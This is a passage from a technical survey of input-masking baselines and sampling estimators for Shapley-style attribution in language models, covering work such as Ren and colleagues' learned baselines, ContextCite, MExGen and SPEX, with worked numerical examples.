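A baseline should remove everything the phrase contributed and contribute nothing of its own. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, describe what happens when it does neither. (The first author is Jie Ren, a different person from the Ren whose group proved the sparsity theorem.)

Their example of a baseline that leaves information behind is a classifier that recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. Suppose this combination adds 1 to the score, and blurring the forehead leaves enough of it visible to preserve 0.4 of that score. The calculation gives the three parts an interaction of only 0.6 and assigns the other 0.4 to the eyes and beak as a pair, although the classifier never used that pair by itself. A baseline can also add information. Black squares over all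 three parts may form a black line, which the classifier may respond to.

Masking part of a text can change a claim instead of removing it. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of a field that reads "Age: 50". Masking the token "5" can leave "Age: 0", which is a false statement about the person. TabSHAP therefore masks the field's name and value together. Similarly, deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a complete review with the opposite opinion. The researcher then measures the difference in score between two claims, rather than the effect of removing one.

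| Replacement | What it can leave in | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The position and length of the gap | A vector that belongs to no word |
| Mean embedding | Features that most words share | A vector that belongs to no word |
| Mask, padding or unknown-word token | The position and length of the gap | Whatever the model has learned about that token |
| Words drawn regardless of context (marginal) | Very little | Nonsensical combinations and new claims |
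| Words drawn to fit the context (conditional) | Anything the context implies about the phrase | New but plausible claims |

Every replacement in the table fails on at least one count. Researchers disagree about which failure matters more and how to recognise one. Some judge a replacement by whether the masked input still looks like something from the training data. Ren and colleagues judge it by its effect on the model's interactions. They consider appearance a poor guide because networks process their inputs differently, and a patch that looks strange to a person may not produce abnormal features in a given network.

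### Averaging over plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, take the view that masked text should look natural. They fill the gap with every word that could stand there and average the results:

p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(y | x with w in place of word i) · p(w | the rest of x)

The classifier under study gives the first factor, the probability of label y after the substitution. BERT gives the second by filling in the blank. The attribution for word i is the log-odds of y for the original sentence minus the log-odds of this average.

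In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. In the base-2 log-odds they use, the comma would get an attribution of 2.5, which is large for a punctuation mark. Replacing the comma with "a" gives a probability of 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the weighted average.

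The full sum requires a model run for each of more than 30,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest. For two masked tokens, the sum runs over pairs of candidates, and each further masked token multiplies the number of terms by the vocabulary size. Most of the 2ⁿ masked states have several phrases missing, so computing an exact average for them is infeasible.

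Kim and colleagues compared their method, marginalisation, with two fixed stand-ins, the padding token (which they call "zero" because its vocabulary index is zero) and the unknown-word token. They replaced up to 20% of each sentence, starting with the words an attribution ranked highest, and measured the area under the curve of the model's probability. A smaller area means the attribution found the influential words sooner. On 700 film reviews, marginalisation scored 0.497, the unknown-word token 0.517 and the padding token 0.528. These differences are small, and the test favours marginalisation because both draw replacement words from BERT.

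Another of their results is easier to interpret. Words that human annotators labelled neutral received an average attribution of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with marginalisation. The labels record people's judgements, so they can't establish which words the classifier used, but the gap fits the comma example, where the padding token itself seems to disturb the classifier. The classifiers were small networks and a fine-tuned BERT, and the best was 86% accurate on film reviews, so the numbers are of historical interest.

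Marginalisation also compares a word with its likely alternatives. In a review that calls a film "a bit disappointing", Kim and colleagues find that "bit" counts against a negative verdict, because a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. This comparison is sensible, but it doesn't measure what happens when the word is missing. The method also fails to remove a word's information when the context makes the word easy to predict. In "Paris, the capital of ▢", a good language model would put "France" back almost every time, so the word would score close to zero however much the model under study relied on it. Drawing replacement words regardless of context avoids this problem, but produces sentences such as "The film was Tuesday good".

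*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. Its score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the response's probability given the whole prompt, and the denominator is its probability when one prompt token could have been anything in the vocabulary. A decoder-only model gives a word's probability only from the words before it, but the rules of probability supply the rest:

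p(w | the rest of the prompt) ∝ p(w | text before) · p(text after | text before, w)

A candidate gets more weight if it also makes the rest of the prompt likely. The model under study can therefore supply its own replacements without BERT, but an exact calculation requires processing the rest of the prompt once for every candidate.

### DiffMask's learned vector

Other researchers let an optimiser choose the stand-in. *Interpretation with Differentiable Masking* (2020) does this with a method called DiffMask. A zero vector may look like nothing, but to a network it is a point in the embedding space like any other, and the later layers still compute something from it. DiffMask therefore treats b as a set of adjustable numbers. A small extra network gives each token a gate z between 0 and 1, and the model receives

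z · (the token's embedding) + (1 − z) · b

A gate value of z = 1 leaves the token intact, and z = 0 replaces it with the baseline b. Training adjusts the gates and b together to close as many gates as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original.

The extra network learns from many examples and bases its decisions on the model's hidden layers, to avoid what the paper calls hindsight bias. A search over a single input may find a word that can be removed without changing the answer, but the model may still have relied on that word when it produced the answer.

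Because all inputs share b, the vector can't store the content of any particular sentence, but it can still carry information about the task. If most reviews in the training data were positive, a vector that pushed every prediction slightly towards "positive" could help the model reproduce its original outputs with fewer words. DiffMask trains the baseline to preserve the output, so the baseline isn't necessarily neutral.

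### How a wrong baseline creates interactions

Ren and colleagues train b for another purpose, to make the list of interactions as short as possible. They motivate this with a function of two variables,

f(x) = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), at the input x_p = 3, x_q = 4

The output is w · 1 · 1 = w. Setting x_p to 2 or x_q to 3 makes the product zero, so Ren and colleagues take 2 and 3 as the correct baselines. The table compares these baselines with 1 and 1.

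| Variables kept | Score, baselines (2, 3) | Interaction | Score, baselines (1, 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2w | 2w |
| x_p | 0 | 0 | −2w | −4w |
| x_q | 0 | 0 | −w | −3w |
| both | w | w | w | 6w |

With the correct baselines, there is one interaction, between x_p and x_q, and each variable gets half of it, a Shapley value of 0.5w. With the other baselines, there are four interactions. The Shapley value of x_p becomes −4w + 3w = −w, and that of x_q becomes −3w + 3w = 0, so x_p seems harmful and x_q seems irrelevant, even though they contributed equally.

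Both results satisfy the conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The values 0.5w and 0.5w add up to w, which is the full score w minus the empty score 0. The values −w and 0 add up to −w, which is the full score w minus the empty score 2w. Checking that the attributions add up correctly therefore can't detect a bad baseline.

The same pattern holds for longer products. Take f(x) = w ∏ (x_j − δ_j), where j runs over the variables in a set S and each δ_j is that variable's correct baseline. Putting baselines b_j into the definition of an interaction gives, for every subset T of S,

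I(T) = w · ∏_{j in T} (x_j − b_j) · ∏_{j in S but not in T} (b_j − δ_j)

If any variable outside T has a correct baseline, its factor b_j − δ_j is zero, so the interaction is zero. A non-zero interaction must therefore contain every variable with a correct baseline, while each variable with a wrong baseline may or may not be included. With m′ wrong baselines, at most 2^{m′} interactions can be non-zero, which is the theorem Ren and colleagues prove.

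A further theorem gives the number of these interactions of order k as C(m′, k − |S| + m′). For a product of ten variables (|S| = 10) with four wrong baselines (m′ = 4), there are 16 interactions instead of one: one of order six, four of order seven, six of order eight, four of order nine, and the original of order ten. Ren and colleagues base their training method on the fact that wrong baselines split a large interaction into many smaller ones.

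### Training the baseline

Ren and colleagues define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest salient interactions, added up over a set of inputs:

b* = argmin_b Σ_x (number of sets S with |I(S | x, b)| > τ)

Here I(S | x, b) is the interaction computed for input x with baseline b, and τ is a small threshold. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest account of the model's outputs may be closest to its actual logic. They also report that images of white noise produce far fewer salient interactions than normal images, which fits the idea that an input without content should have few.

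Minimising this count directly is infeasible for inputs of realistic size, because each evaluation of b requires all 2ⁿ masked states of every input, and an optimiser needs many evaluations. The count also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Ren and colleagues instead use a procedure with several steps.

1. Replace the count with a sum of absolute values, and include only interactions of low order. Wrong baselines break large interactions into smaller ones, so a penalty on the small ones should push b towards the correct values.
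2. Avoid computing the interactions one by one. The change in score when phrase i joins a set S of kept phrases, v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S), equals the sum of I(L ∪ {i}) over all subsets L of S. If S is small, this change contains only low-order interactions.
3. Penalise the size of these changes for sets S of up to λ phrases. One version of the loss penalises each change separately, and another penalises the average change over all sets of the same size.
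4. Start b at zero or at the average input, and adjust it by stochastic gradient descent, which follows gradients estimated from random samples.

λ is set to half the number of variables for formulas and tables, and to a fifth for images. The baseline b is trained so that restoring one phrase makes little difference while most of the others are missing.

That goal is not always appropriate. In the invented film review, "good" on its own changed the score by −2, and a model could well respond this way to a single strong word. The penalty treats a real effect of this kind the same as one that a bad baseline created. It can also miss errors. If a product of ten variables has two wrong baselines, the resulting interactions have orders eight, nine and ten. With λ = 5, the loss excludes sets that large, so it is zero and the optimiser corrects neither baseline.

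Fitting b to a single input has a more basic problem. In the two-variable example, if the baselines are (3, 4), the input's own values, masking changes nothing. Every score is then w, and every interaction is zero except the constant for the empty set. This is as good as the correct answer by the sparsity objective, even though the baseline has removed no information. Fitting one b to many different inputs rules this out, since a single value can't equal all of them. Ren and colleagues allow both shared baselines and separate ones for each input.

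### Tests on images, tables and formulas

To measure both failures together, Ren and colleagues mask a random part of an image and calculate the ratio

R = average of (Σ|I′(S)| − Σ|I_noise(S)|) / Σ|I(S)|

I′ is an interaction in the masked image, I is one in the original image, and I_noise is one in an image of white noise. Removing existing interactions lowers R, and creating new ones raises it. The experiment used 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each divided into an 8 × 8 grid.

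| Baseline | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |
| Mean | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blurred image | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
| Conditional | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Learned | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |

The zero baseline did so badly on digits that the masked images had more interaction strength than the originals, even after subtracting the noise. The mean was the best fixed baseline on digits but the worst on photographs, so a baseline that works for one kind of data may not work for another. The learned baseline did best on both, but its training minimises something very close to what R measures. R also doesn't show whether a baseline leaves old interactions or adds new ones. The comparison used only 20 images per dataset, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

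Formulas allow a stricter test because their structure is known. Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions whose variables are 0 or 1, such as sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5) − x₄x₅ + 0.25(x₆ + x₇)². The sigmoid outputs a value between 0 and 1, which is high in this function only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. The baseline should therefore be 1 for x₃ and 0 for the other variables. Training recovered between 98.06% and 98.70% of the baselines, depending on the loss and the starting point.

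The test is easier than those figures suggest. A learned value counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true one, so the method only had to choose between 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues print the true baselines for three of the functions, and answering 0 every time would get 21 of those 26 baselines right, or 81%. On a separate set of functions by Tsang and others, the method recovered between 87% and 92% of the baselines. Ren and colleagues could determine a correct baseline for only 61 of the 92 variables in those functions. The other third had no clear value for absence, even though the formulas were known.

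They then checked whether the learned baselines give correct Shapley values on formulas built from sums, differences and products. They counted a value as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value.

| Baseline | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Learned | 100% |
| Zero | 82.88% |
| SHAP's baseline values | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Conditional | 66.00% |
| Kernel SHAP | 33.88% |

These results depend on which attributions are treated as correct. For 3x₁x₂ + 5x₃x₄ + x₅ with every variable at 1, Ren and colleagues assume three interactions, because that is the simplest reading, and divide each one's value equally among its variables. The "correct" attribution is the one that follows from the fewest interactions, and the method searches for the baseline that produces the fewest. A perfect score therefore shows that the optimiser found such a baseline, but not that fewest interactions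 is the right definition of absence.

One formula from Ren and colleagues illustrates the problem. It contains the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91), with x₅ = 1. They take 0.91 as the baseline and 0.10 as the true Shapley value, so they count the value of 1.15 that a zero baseline gives as an error. But the term can also be written as 1.15x₅ − 1.05, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged and makes zero look like the natural baseline and 1.15 the natural value.

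A test on a decision tree depends less on the method's own principle, because the correct answers come from the tree's structure. The learned baseline was 96.84% accurate on this test, compared with 92.99% for zero and 93.37% for SHAP's baseline values, a much narrower lead than on the formulas. On census data, Ren and colleagues found their result more believable because it ranked occupation above marital status as an influence on predicted income, which matched their experience of life. The plausibility of that ranking is weak evidence of how the network makes its predictions.

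Their last experiment starts from adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They set b to the altered image, trained b, and measured its distance from the unaltered original. For one network on MNIST the distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43, but for the network on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. Ren and colleagues count this as a success because the training removed abnormal interactions. The result also means that a baseline with few interactions can look almost exactly like an ordinary picture of a digit, even though it is supposed to represent a missing one.

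These experiments all used formulas, tables or images, not language models. The baseline for each variable is a single number in a formula but a vector of thousands of numbers in a language model, and nobody knows which vector is correct.

### What language-model studies use

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the criminal-law study, adopts Ren and colleagues' method. For each of a case's ten phrases, the researchers train one baseline vector b_i, used in all masked states, to give the sparsest interactions. When they describe masking, they don't say where the training starts or whether different legal cases share the vectors.

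Models of the size studied, 7 to 14 billion parameters, typically have embeddings of about 4,000 to 5,000 numbers. If each of ten phrases has its own baseline, rather than sharing one, there are some 40,000 or more numbers to adjust and only 1,024 scores for a single case. An optimiser could then shorten the list of interactions in ways that have little to do with absence, including by moving b_i back towards the phrase's own embedding. The check that masking all ten phrases changes the judgment rules out a complete collapse of this kind but not a partial one.

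The study learns its baseline and chooses its AND-OR split separately, but both with the aim of producing few interactions, so a short list of interactions is partly a result of those choices. The list would be stronger evidence about the model if it stayed short and kept the same entries under a baseline that wasn't trained to shorten it.

Qin and colleagues, who studied sensitivity to prompt wording in 50 models, use a fixed token for each model, which they describe as a dedicated mask token that removes the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, makes the same claim in the same words. Both papers argue for the token by listing the faults of zero and mean baselines, mostly with examples from images, but they cite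 no measurement showing that the token is free of those faults.

Qin and colleagues used the model's unknown-word token if it had a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token, neither of which is a mask token in BERT's sense.

| Models | Token in place of a masked word |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, InternLM2 | Unknown-word token |
| Llama 3 | Reserved token, used as padding |
| Most Qwen models, OLMo 2 | End-of-text token, used as padding |
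| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Padding token for images |
| First-generation OLMo, OLMoE | Padding token |

There is little reason to expect a model to treat these tokens as neutral gaps. Padding makes texts in a batch equally long, and training normally ignores those positions, so the model has had little chance to learn what a padding token means inside a sentence. An end-of-text token has the wrong meaning, since it usually marks the boundary between two unrelated documents. The choice of token also varies within a model family. One comparison of Qwen3 models by size uses an image token to mask inputs for the 8B and 14B versions, but an end-of-text token for smaller and larger ones.

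Kim and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test of the claim, because it used the same two kinds of token that Qin and colleagues prefer. Both did worse than plausible words, and the padding token gave neutral words more than three times as much attribution as plausible replacements did. Kim and colleagues didn't try BERT's own mask token on their classifiers because they expected it to be out of distribution, since it never appeared in the classifiers' training for the task. Those classifiers were small, and a large decoder-only model may handle such tokens better, but that would need to be measured.

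*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite position from Qin and colleagues, arguing that decoder-only models have no trained baseline and never learned to read zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information. Its own model saw a mask token throughout training, so that token is a more meaningful baseline for that model. This argument is also based on how models are trained, not on an experiment. But the difference between the models is real, so the argument has a stronger basis than the claim of freedom from artefacts, which rests only on a name.

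Other papers' choices vary just as much. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for dividing a change in score among prompt tokens, uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as its baseline. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that process both images and text, replaces words in the question with padding tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the tokens but blocks attention to them. This removes a token's information only if the block is in place while the model processes the prompt. Otherwise, the representations of later tokens already contain some of that information.

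### Tests of the choice in decoder-only models

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) includes one of the few direct comparisons of baselines. The paper introduces a family of gradient-based attribution methods and evaluates them with deletion tests on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. The main tests replace the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors. The researchers then repeated the whole benchmark with each model family's padding token. One of their own methods had the best average, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On LLaMA and Qwen, its ranking against competing methods also stayed the same. They don't report that the ranking held for Gemma.

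This is reassuring for anyone comparing attribution methods in a deletion test, but it is weaker evidence about baselines, because two poor stand-ins could easily produce the same ranking. The paper also shows how hard it is to find a neutral token. Its researchers avoid tokens that mark the beginning or end of a sequence, since these can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Yet Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so the Qwen results depend on the kind of token they wanted to avoid. *DeltaTrace* deliberately uses such a token.

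*Jacobian Scopes* changes the embeddings, but a researcher can also state in words that something is missing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tests this with GPT-5-mini, which answers survey questions in the role of a person described by a list of attributes. The researchers either deleted the three most influential attributes or marked them "not recorded". Deletion changed 52.9% of the answers and marking changed 54.3%. Repeating an identical prompt changed about 29.5%, so the two edits changed roughly 23 to 25 percentage points more answers than the model's ordinary variation. The share of responses giving the most common answer rose from 45.1% to 55.0% with deletion and to 54.8% with marking.

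Here the choice of stand-in barely changed the totals, though different stand-ins could have changed different answers. In an earlier run of the experiment, when the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the one ranked next became the leading predictor in 13 of 15 outcomes. The model had switched to another cue, and even a perfectly neutral stand-in would not have prevented that change in its behaviour.

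The agreement between deletion and marking may also be specific to this kind of prompt. A list of attributes still reads naturally with one entry missing, and people do write "not recorded" in such lists. But deleting a word like "not" from the middle of a sentence reverses the meaning, and people have no ordinary phrase to mark the word as missing.

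## Estimating attributions from fewer masked states

Even with a fixed baseline, a prompt with 100 phrases has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ masked states, far too many to run. Researchers instead run the model on a few dozen to a few tens of thousands of states and estimate the attributions from the resulting scores. Most methods reduce the number of runs needed by making assumptions about the states they skip.

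### Random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the phrases could arrive, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. This is permutation sampling:

1. Shuffle the phrases into a random order.
2. Start with every phrase masked and restore the phrases in that order, running the model after each one.
3. Credit each phrase with the change in score when it arrives.
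4. Repeat with new orders and average each phrase's changes.

One order of 100 phrases takes 99 new runs, because all orders share the fully masked prompt and the full prompt. Fifty orders take about 5,000 runs.

The method assumes nothing about the model, and the estimates always add up to the total change in score. However, they have random error, typically equal to the standard deviation of a phrase's changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. In the three-phrase film example, the changes for "good" (−2 or +1, depending on the order) have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 50 orders, the typical error is 0.21, which is usually small enough to get the sign of the average change, −0.5, right. If a phrase's changes varied as much but averaged only 0.05, it would take 900 orders to reduce the typical error to 0.05.

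With a decoder-only classifier, a single run can score every state in the left-to-right order. The classifier can make a prediction after every token, and each prediction depends only on the tokens so far. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) treats the prediction after a token as the score of the input with all later tokens masked. With the film scores, this order gives "film" 0, "not" 0.5 and "good" 1.0, whereas the Shapley values are 0, 2.0 and −0.5. They differ because "not" always comes before "good" in this order, so the state with "good" alone never occurs.

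To cover other masked states, Kariyappa and colleagues also run randomly masked versions of the text and combine all the intermediate predictions in a regression. They tested this on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, both fine-tuned to classify text. The shortcut is less suitable for a chat prompt that puts its question last, because halfway through the review the model has not yet read the question, so there is no answer to score.

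### Linear fits

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the model with a simple formula that holds near the original prompt. The researcher masks random sets of phrases, records the scores, and finds the weights w that minimise

Σ_S π(S) · [ v(x_S) − w₀ − Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ ]² + λR(w)

Here π(S) gives more importance to masked samples that resemble the original prompt, and R(w) is a penalty that keeps the weights small or limits how many are nonzero. The weight wᵢ is the attribution for phrase i. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIME by default draws thousands of samples regardless of the prompt's length, and chooses how many phrases to mask uniformly at random, from one to all of them.

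Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, sets the importance of each state so that the same kind of regression gives Shapley values:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match those two scores exactly. The other weights are largest for states that are almost empty or almost full. For 100 phrases, about a fifth of their total is on states with one phrase kept or one phrase masked. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every state, and an estimate with random error if it uses a sample.

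A linear fit also has an error that more runs can't remove. The table shows the best linear fits to the film scores, leaving out "film", which has no effect.

| Phrases kept | Output score | Fit with equal weights | Kernel SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| not | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| good | −2 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| not, good | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Both fits give "not" a weight of 2.0 and "good" a weight of −0.5. The fit that counts all states equally is wrong by 0.75 on every state. Kernel SHAP is exact on the two states it has to match and wrong by 1.5 on the others. These are the best linear fits to the complete table, so only an extra term for the pair would remove the error.

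When two phrases depend on each other more strongly, a linear fit can miss both. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which is praise only because "never" and "fails" occur together. Suppose the score is 1 when the model receives both words or neither, and −1 when it receives only one. The best linear fit then gives both words a weight of zero and predicts 0 for every state. Leave-one-out gives each word an attribution of 2, but doesn't show that their effects depend on each other.

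### Sparse regression on sentences

An ordinary linear fit needs at least as many runs as it has weights. *ContextCite* uses fewer by assuming that most sentences in the context don't matter.

1. Keep each sentence with probability one half and delete the rest.
2. Record the log-odds of the original response, or of one statement in it.
3. After 32 to 256 runs, fit a linear model with LASSO, a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
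4. Use the remaining weights as attributions.

One example is a question about the weather in Antarctica, with 98 sentences of context and only 32 runs. Two sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both is about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, so a sparse linear model fits well.

To check the assumption more widely, the researchers deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. Only a few deletions at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement by Llama-3-8B. This supports sparsity, but deleting one sentence at a time misses sentences that repeat one another.

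Random deletion can handle a little repetition. If two sentences state the same fact, a quarter of the runs delete both, so both get a positive weight where leave-one-out would give them zero. But if ten sentences state the fact, each run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of deleting them all. There is a 97% chance that none of 32 runs does so, in which case the fit would find no effect. Permutation sampling avoids this problem because every order starts with all ten sentences masked, and the effect is credited to whichever is unmasked first.

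A test with planted instructions comes closer to having a known answer. The researchers inserted hostile instructions into articles and selected cases in which the model obeyed. *ContextCite* ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. One apparent failure, on an article about Tupper Lake, New York, may have been correct. The highest-ranked sentence described a protester who set himself on fire, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article even without the planted text. Two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each, and a planted command that takes over the response is easier to find than an ordinary influence.

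### From sentences to words

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of model runs by starting with large units of text and splitting only the important units into smaller ones.

1. Use a parser to divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words.
2. Compute attributions for the largest units.
3. Split the highest-scoring units into smaller ones and leave the others whole.
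4. Compute attributions for the mixed list, and repeat if necessary.

In a context of 50 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 1,000 words at ten runs per unit takes 10,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 500. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words then leaves 47 sentences and 60 words. Scoring these 107 units takes another 1,070 runs, for a total of 1,570.

At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses five or ten runs per unit and masks only a few units at a time, so its weights describe prompts close to the original. L-SHAP estimates a unit's effect while masking different sets of its neighbours. If it considers two neighbours on each side and masks at most two of them at once, it needs no more than 22 runs per unit, however long the text is. L-SHAP assumes that distant units don't interact, which is doubtful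 when an answer combines facts from different documents.

Starting with sentences can also hide important words. A sentence with one strong reason for the answer and one strong reason against it may score near zero, and MExGen would then never split it.

*AttriBoT* also goes from coarse units to fine ones, and can run a smaller proxy model in place of the target model. Attributions from smaller proxies agree less with the target model's.

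### Recovering interactions with an error-correcting code

None of these methods shows which phrases interact. Testing every group soon becomes impossible, since 1,000 phrases form 499,500 pairs and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Kang and colleagues note that earlier interaction methods handle only about 20 phrases. Their algorithm, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large.

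SPEX rewrites the table of scores as a Fourier transform:

v(x_S) = Σ_K F(K) · (−1)^{|K∩S|}

Each set of phrases K has a coefficient F(K), which enters with a plus sign if the prompt keeps an even number of the phrases in K and with a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. In the film example, F is −1 for "not", 0.25 for "good", 0.75 for the pair and 0 for every other set. With only "good" kept, the score is −1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = −2, as it should be. The interactions follow from

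I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{K⊇S} F(K)

which gives 4 × 0.75 = 3 for the pair, the same as before.

This detour helps because random errors accumulate in the interactions but tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient, which is an average of all the scores with plus and minus signs. For ten phrases, a coefficient's typical error is 1/32 of the error in a single score.

The algorithm finds the large coefficients without testing the sets one by one.

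1. Run the model on a structured block of 256 masked states. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 sums, and every coefficient belongs to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Switch a chosen group of phrases between kept and masked throughout the block, and run it again. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its phrases. The sign changes over several such switches therefore identify the phrases in the set.
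3. Choose the switches from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code once common in digital communications. The decoder can then identify the set even if noise has reversed some of the signs.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from every other sum that contains it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. Repeat until the decoder finds nothing more.

Kang and colleagues use three blocks and a code that allows for sets of up to about five phrases. This takes roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs for n phrases, or about 26,000 for 100 phrases and 38,000 for 1,000. With fewer than 14 phrases, running every masked state takes fewer runs than the formula gives.

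If many interactions matter, the large coefficients end up in the same sums and the decoder can't separate them. The chance that a large coefficient is the only one in its sum within a block falls from 83% when there are 50 of them to 2% when there are 1,000. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. An OR rule over ten sentences also causes this problem, because its effect spreads over 1,023 equally small coefficients and none stands out from the noise.

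Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That explanation is plausible, but replacing the four words to tell a different story would test it more directly.

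*ProxySPEX* (2025) replaces the code with a tree model. It fits the tree to the scores of masked prompts, then searches the tree for interactions. For the film scores, a tree could split first on whether the prompt keeps "not" and then on whether it keeps "good". Its four end points would be the four scores in the earlier table, and since no split uses "film", no interaction can involve it. The search therefore only has to consider phrases that occur together on a branch, rather than every set of phrases.

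Trees can miss interactions because the usual fitting procedure adds one question at a time, choosing the one that most improves the prediction. In the idealised "never fails" example, asking about either word alone improves nothing, so the procedure doesn't favour starting with the right pair. Trees find interactions more easily when the phrases also have some effect separately, as in the film example.

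### Predicting new masked inputs

The most direct test of an estimate is to mask the prompt in new ways and compare the predicted scores with the real ones. Researchers have tested the methods quite differently, and only on models released before 2025.

| Method | Length of the prompts | Models | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 166 sentences on average, depending on the dataset | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini | Rank correlation with the effects of random deletions |
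| MExGen | News articles and encyclopedia paragraphs | DistilBART, Flan-UL2, Flan-T5-Large | Deletion tests |
| SPEX | 8 to 2,047 words, or 8 to 127 sentences | DistilBERT, Llama-3.2-3B | Squared error on 10,000 random masks per prompt |

Kang and colleagues measure accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. The equal-weight linear fit in the film example has an R² of 0.65, and the interaction between "not" and "good" accounts for the remaining 0.35. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions that combine several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP). With the same number of runs for each method, SPEX reproduced the scores of long inputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions. On short inputs, it was about as accurate as methods that list every interaction.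 This is good evidence that interactions matter in these tasks.

Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients in their fitted models are non-zero. But a 400-word prompt has about 10¹²⁰ coefficients, so any list of non-zero coefficients short enough to store would look just as sparse.

*ContextCite* measured squared error too, on news summaries and on Natural Questions, a set of search queries paired with Wikipedia pages. LASSO reached a low error with far fewer runs than ordinary regression, as expected if few sentences matter. The main comparison used HotpotQA, news summaries and another set of Wikipedia questions. In it, the predicted effects of random deletions had a high rank correlation with the real effects. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it would stay high even if every predicted effect were double the real one.

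The preprint of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) evaluates MExGen with deletion tests, which don't show how accurately C-LIME's linear model predicts the score of a new masked prompt.

The choice of test masks also limits what a good test score shows. If a test keeps each of 100 phrases independently with probability one half, more than 99% of the masked prompts keep between 35 and 65 phrases. A fit can predict the results for those prompts well and still be wrong about the effect of removing a single phrase, which is often what a user wants to know.

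Held-out error measures only the accuracy of the estimate, so even a perfect fit doesn't show that the baseline represents absence well. Kang and colleagues replace words with an unknown-word token, while *ContextCite* deletes sentences. If many unknown-word tokens make a model's output more negative, that effect is part of the scores, and an accurate estimate will reproduce it. Two methods with different baselines could both have an R² near 1 and still give the same phrase scores with opposite signs.

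### Models that return only text

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text without probabilities, so researchers can't re-score the original answer. MExGen has the model write a new answer for each masked prompt and measures how similar it is to the original, for example by comparing embeddings or using another model to check whether one answer implies the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these measures give attributions close to those from log-probabilities. This approach still needs the same number of runs per prompt, and each run has to generate a whole answer.

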